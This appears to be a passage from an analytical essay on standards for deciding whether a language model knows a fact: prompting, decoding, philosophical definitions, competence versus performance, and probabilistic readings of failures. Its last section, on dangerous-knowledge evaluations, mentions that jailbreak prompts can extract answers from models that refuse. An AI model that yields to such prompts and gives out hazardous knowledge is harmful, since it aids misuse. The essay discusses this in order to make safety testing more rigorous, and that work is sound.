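The table applies each standard in its plain form to cases where it might go wrong. It applies the decoding standard as if someone could read a person's memory directly, and as if the encrypted book were part of its owner's memory.

| Case | Some prompt | Every fair prompt | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can answer only if the question nearly gives the answer away | knows | does not know | does not know |
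| A person remembers a name only after a reminder | knows | does not know | knows |
| A person owns an encrypted book but has no key | does not know | does not know | knows |
| A classifier supplies an answer that the network never stored | does not know | does not know | knows |

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" as an extreme example of a leading question. A model can follow this instruction without adding anything. They think most machine-learning researchers hold a more careful some-prompt standard, by which a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably over many questions under some set of conditions. The instruction fails this standard because it produces 57 for every other sum too. A program that picks every word at random also fails, though it would eventually produce any answer.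 But a researcher could still get correct answers by working out each sum and putting the result in a new instruction.

A single fact is harder to test than addition, which can be checked with other sums. Suppose a man cannot name his first teacher until a friend mentions the school. Most people would say he knew the name all along, so requiring a correct answer to every prompt seems too strict. The important question is how much a prompt would help someone who never knew the fact. Mentioning the school would not help a stranger, whereas "It was a Scottish name" would help a little and "It rhymes with 'town'" would help a lot. Testing a model on invented subjects also measures how much a prompt helps without knowledge of the fact.

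Someone who owns an encrypted book without the key has all its facts but cannot use them, which is a good reason to distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. Similarly, according to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a neural network even though the feature contributes little to what the network does.

Ciphers also show why the decoding standard needs limits. In a one-time pad, the key *k* is as long as the message *m*, and the encrypted text *c* combines the two bit by bit:

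$$c = m \oplus k$$

Here ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For any other message *m′* of the same length, the key *c* ⊕ *m′* turns the same encrypted text into *m′*. Someone free to choose the key could therefore "decode" a page of Shakespeare from a page of random bits, but the words would come from the key. A classifier with enough adjustable weights can similarly supply the answers itself, which is why Hewitt and Liang's classifiers could learn labels that had nothing to do with the language model. But a key much shorter than the text it reveals can't contain that text. Likewise, if a small classifier trained on some facts is accurate on thousands of unrelated ones, it must be getting the answers, or at least clues to them, from the network.

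### Definitions from philosophy

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each one. The table gives simplified versions of the definitions.

| To know a true statement is to… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
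| believe it and all that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| believe it with a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| have it in one's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| believe it as a result of aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| believe it and make correct predictions from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

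For a model, "believing" a statement means giving it high confidence relative to the alternatives. The survey did not mention the first row's requirement about consequences, so its answers may concern a simpler definition.

A store of knowledge is the closest of the five definitions to decoding, and it was the least popular. Fierro and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody has identified a separate component of a language model that holds its knowledge. The most popular definition, which involves aiming at the truth, excludes lucky guesses. Fierro and colleagues mention that researchers could approximate it by discarding facts that a model can still predict after a critical part of the question is removed. Cao and colleagues exposed guessing similarly by hiding the subject and asking only "___ was born in ___".

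Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on the definition of knowing. Fierro and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B knows that platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, and that they have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore doesn't meet the first definition in the table. It meets the second, because it gave a sound explanation when the researchers asked for one, and the last, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases.

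The first definition seems too strict for people as well. A biology student could easily give the same four answers, taking "mammals do not lay eggs" as a generalisation with exceptions. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. For example, people can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem. Still, the definition is useful because it tests related facts, which could expose an answer that a model has only memorised as a string of words.

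The respondents also disagreed about whether current language models know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while computer scientists were almost evenly divided (34% yes, 31% no). Some disputes over whether tests understate what models know may therefore be about what "know" means.

### The argument from competence and performance

Critics of word-prediction probes rely on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction mainly to programs that recognise images, but the argument carries over to language models:

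1. Performance on a test depends on competence and on other conditions, such as memory, attention and the form of the answer.
2. Those other conditions can cause a failure even when the competence is there.
3. Machines face such conditions too, though not always the same ones as people.
4. A failure is therefore evidence of missing competence only to the extent that the tester has ruled out the other conditions.

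Evidence from people strongly supports the second premise. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. Their poor hand control hides what they know. Adults who know that Noah built the ark often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that early or small language models often made the same mistake.

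In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle relevant to the third premise. One is the task demand, which Hu and Frank studied. Another is a limit on computation. They cite an experimental model that can process the same text for more or fewer steps before it predicts a word. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and needed larger jars. With few steps it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct "glow sticks". The weights and the prompt were the same, so the first answer did not show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

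The remaining obstacle is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, first memorise the sums in their training data. They then develop a general method, but the memorised answers interfere with it on new sums until further training removes them. A familiar but wrong association could cause a factual error in a similar way if it outweighs the right one, as "Cicero?" did when it displaced "Plato" in BERT's predictions.

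The argument is a sound reason not to infer ignorance from a failed prompt, but it gives no reason to infer knowledge. Grzankowski and colleagues add that one may explain a failure away only if the explanation is better than the simpler one, that the model lacks the capacity. A misleading prompt is a good explanation if the model answers correctly under several other wordings, but a poor one if it has never answered correctly under any.

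Hu and Levy suggest measuring a model's competence by the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance by its answers to questions. This fitted the models they tested in 2023. But Song and colleagues later found that the largest open models judge grammar more accurately when asked about it than when their judgments are inferred from sentence probabilities. On Hu and Levy's proposal, those models would perform better than their competence allows, so sentence probabilities can't capture everything they know.

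### Knowledge that ordinary use does not bring out

One can accept the argument from competence and performance and still object to calling such a capacity knowledge. If a fact comes out only after a hundred words of the original Wikipedia article, a user who asks a plain question gets no benefit from it. Crediting the model with the fact also leads to bad predictions about how it will behave. Some recent definitions build this objection in. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability only if its average score *m*, taken over a range of questions *q* and prompts *p*, is significantly above a baseline *τ*, and if small changes in wording do not undo the result:

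$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\big[m(q,p)\big] \ge \tau$$

One lucky or carefully optimised prompt barely changes this average. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or adjusting a model's internal activations can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. "Latent" seems a better word than "known" for facts that a model produces only with a special prompt.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of standard affects a score. It tested models with paired questions about chains of "front" and "behind" relations. On chains of length 1,024, GPT-4.1 got 73.1% of answers right on average, but it got both questions right in only 56.8% of pairs. These figures imply that it got at least one right in 89.4% of pairs. Its score would therefore be 89.4% under a some-prompt standard and 56.8% under an every-prompt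 standard. Of the three figures, 89.4% is the most inflated by luck, because a model that guessed independently between two possible answers would get at least one question in a pair right 75% of the time.

The objection is weaker when the remedy is easy to apply. When models trained to think were allowed to do so, they recalled about half of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly. Someone who had concluded that those facts were absent would have wrongly predicted that thinking could not help. They might also have chosen the wrong fix, adding new training data when the model needed better prompting or training in recall.

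### When to stop blaming the test

If a critic can blame the prompt for any failure, no result can count against the claim that a model knows something. Dentella and colleagues raised this worry about knowledge of grammar, and it applies equally to knowledge of facts. The best protection is to name the suspected obstacle in advance, remove it, and accept the result.

Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Firestone describes how researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the language's syntax. Because signing does not require speech, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak had been.

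Firestone reports a similar result for machines. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and people found the task easy, so neither the form of the answer nor any human limitation explains the difference.

Attributing a model's failures to the prompt has had mixed success by this test. Correcting the grammar of a faulty template showed that BERT encoded many facts about citizenship that it had seemed to lack. But when Chlapanis and colleagues gave models the instructions that Weir and colleagues' models had not received, the models still listed very different properties from those that people listed.

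### Words without definitions

Fluent use of a word can also make a model appear to know more than it does. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, studied quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model can run on an ordinary computer. They tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, using ready-made versions from two providers. These versions were compressed to different degrees, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. The researchers asked each version to write sentences containing each of 429 rare English words and to define each word in one sentence.

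In every model below 2 billion parameters, the strongest compression reduced the number of correct definitions by 20–67%. This drop was typically several times larger than the drop in how often the models included the word in a sentence. Before compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Afterwards it did not recognise "dirge" as an English word, yet it still put the word into every sentence, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe". Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions. Qwen2.5, for example, lost 66.6% of its correct definitions at 1.5 billion parameters but 3.6% at 7 billion.

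The prompt supplied the word, so including it required little more than copying. Copying unsurprisingly survived better than defining, but the comparison shows that including a word in a fluent sentence is poor evidence that a model knows its meaning.

The claim that the models no longer know these words is less secure, because it rests mostly on failed prompts. Compression might have damaged recall but left some of the meaning encoded. Singh and colleagues found that definitions of common words suffered less, so the models had not simply lost the ability to write definitions. The sentence about Europe is independent evidence that the meaning is gone, at least in that case, because using the word properly did not require defining it.

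### What one wrong answer shows

How much a wrong answer says about a model's knowledge depends heavily on how many facts of that kind the model encodes. Let *e* be that share, *m* the share of encoded facts that the model misses, and *g* its chance of answering correctly by luck when it does not encode the fact. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it encodes a fact it has just got wrong is

$$P(\text{encoded} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{m\,e}{m\,e + (1-g)(1-e)}$$

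Suppose that a model misses 17% of the facts it encodes and gets 1% of the others right by luck. The 17% is close to GPT-5's failure rate on direct questions about encoded facts in the study by Calderon and colleagues, and the 1% is an assumption. If the model encodes 95% of such facts, then

$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.95}{0.17 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.1615}{0.2110} \approx 77\%$$

| Share of such facts encoded (%) | Chance that a missed fact is encoded (%) |
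|---|---|
| 95 | 77 |
| 85 | 49 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 15 | 3 |

The top and bottom rows roughly match the strongest models and the smallest Gemma 3 on facts from Wikipedia, so the same wrong answer is probably a failure of recall in a strong model, while the small one almost certainly doesn't encode the fact. A small model would miss more than 17% of what it encodes, but even a miss rate of 90% would raise the chance that it encodes a fact it got wrong only from 3% to 14%. The luck rate matters even less, since raising it from 1% to 10% would change the 77% in the top row to 78%.

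The weak point of the calculation is the estimate that 95% of the facts are encoded. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test was lenient, and models may have inferred some correct completions from the text instead of recalling them. If the true share were 85%, a wrong answer would leave about even odds that the model had encoded the fact. The share could be far lower for obscure facts outside Wikipedia.

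More wrong answers strengthen the evidence that a model lacks a fact only if they are partly independent. With 95% of facts encoded, a second independent failure would lower the chance that the fact is encoded from 77% to 36%, and a third would lower it to 9%. But if the model fails on the same facts every time, the chance stays at 77%. Ten similar paraphrases may therefore reveal less than the combination of one reworded question, one question with related facts in the prompt, and one attempt with thinking.

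### Testing for dangerous knowledge

The same reasoning applies when evaluators want to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, such as how to develop a pathogen. The some-prompt standard is usually the right one here, because a person who wants to misuse a model needs only one prompt that works. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, any situation in which a model succeeds may be a concern, and that "jailbreak" prompts can get answers from models that normally refuse. A low score on plain questions is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. More generally, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that failing a test does not prove that a capacity is absent, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis. The evidence becomes much stronger if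 the score stays low after evaluators have tried varied wordings, worked examples, long thinking, jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning can miss something, as it did with the invented employers.
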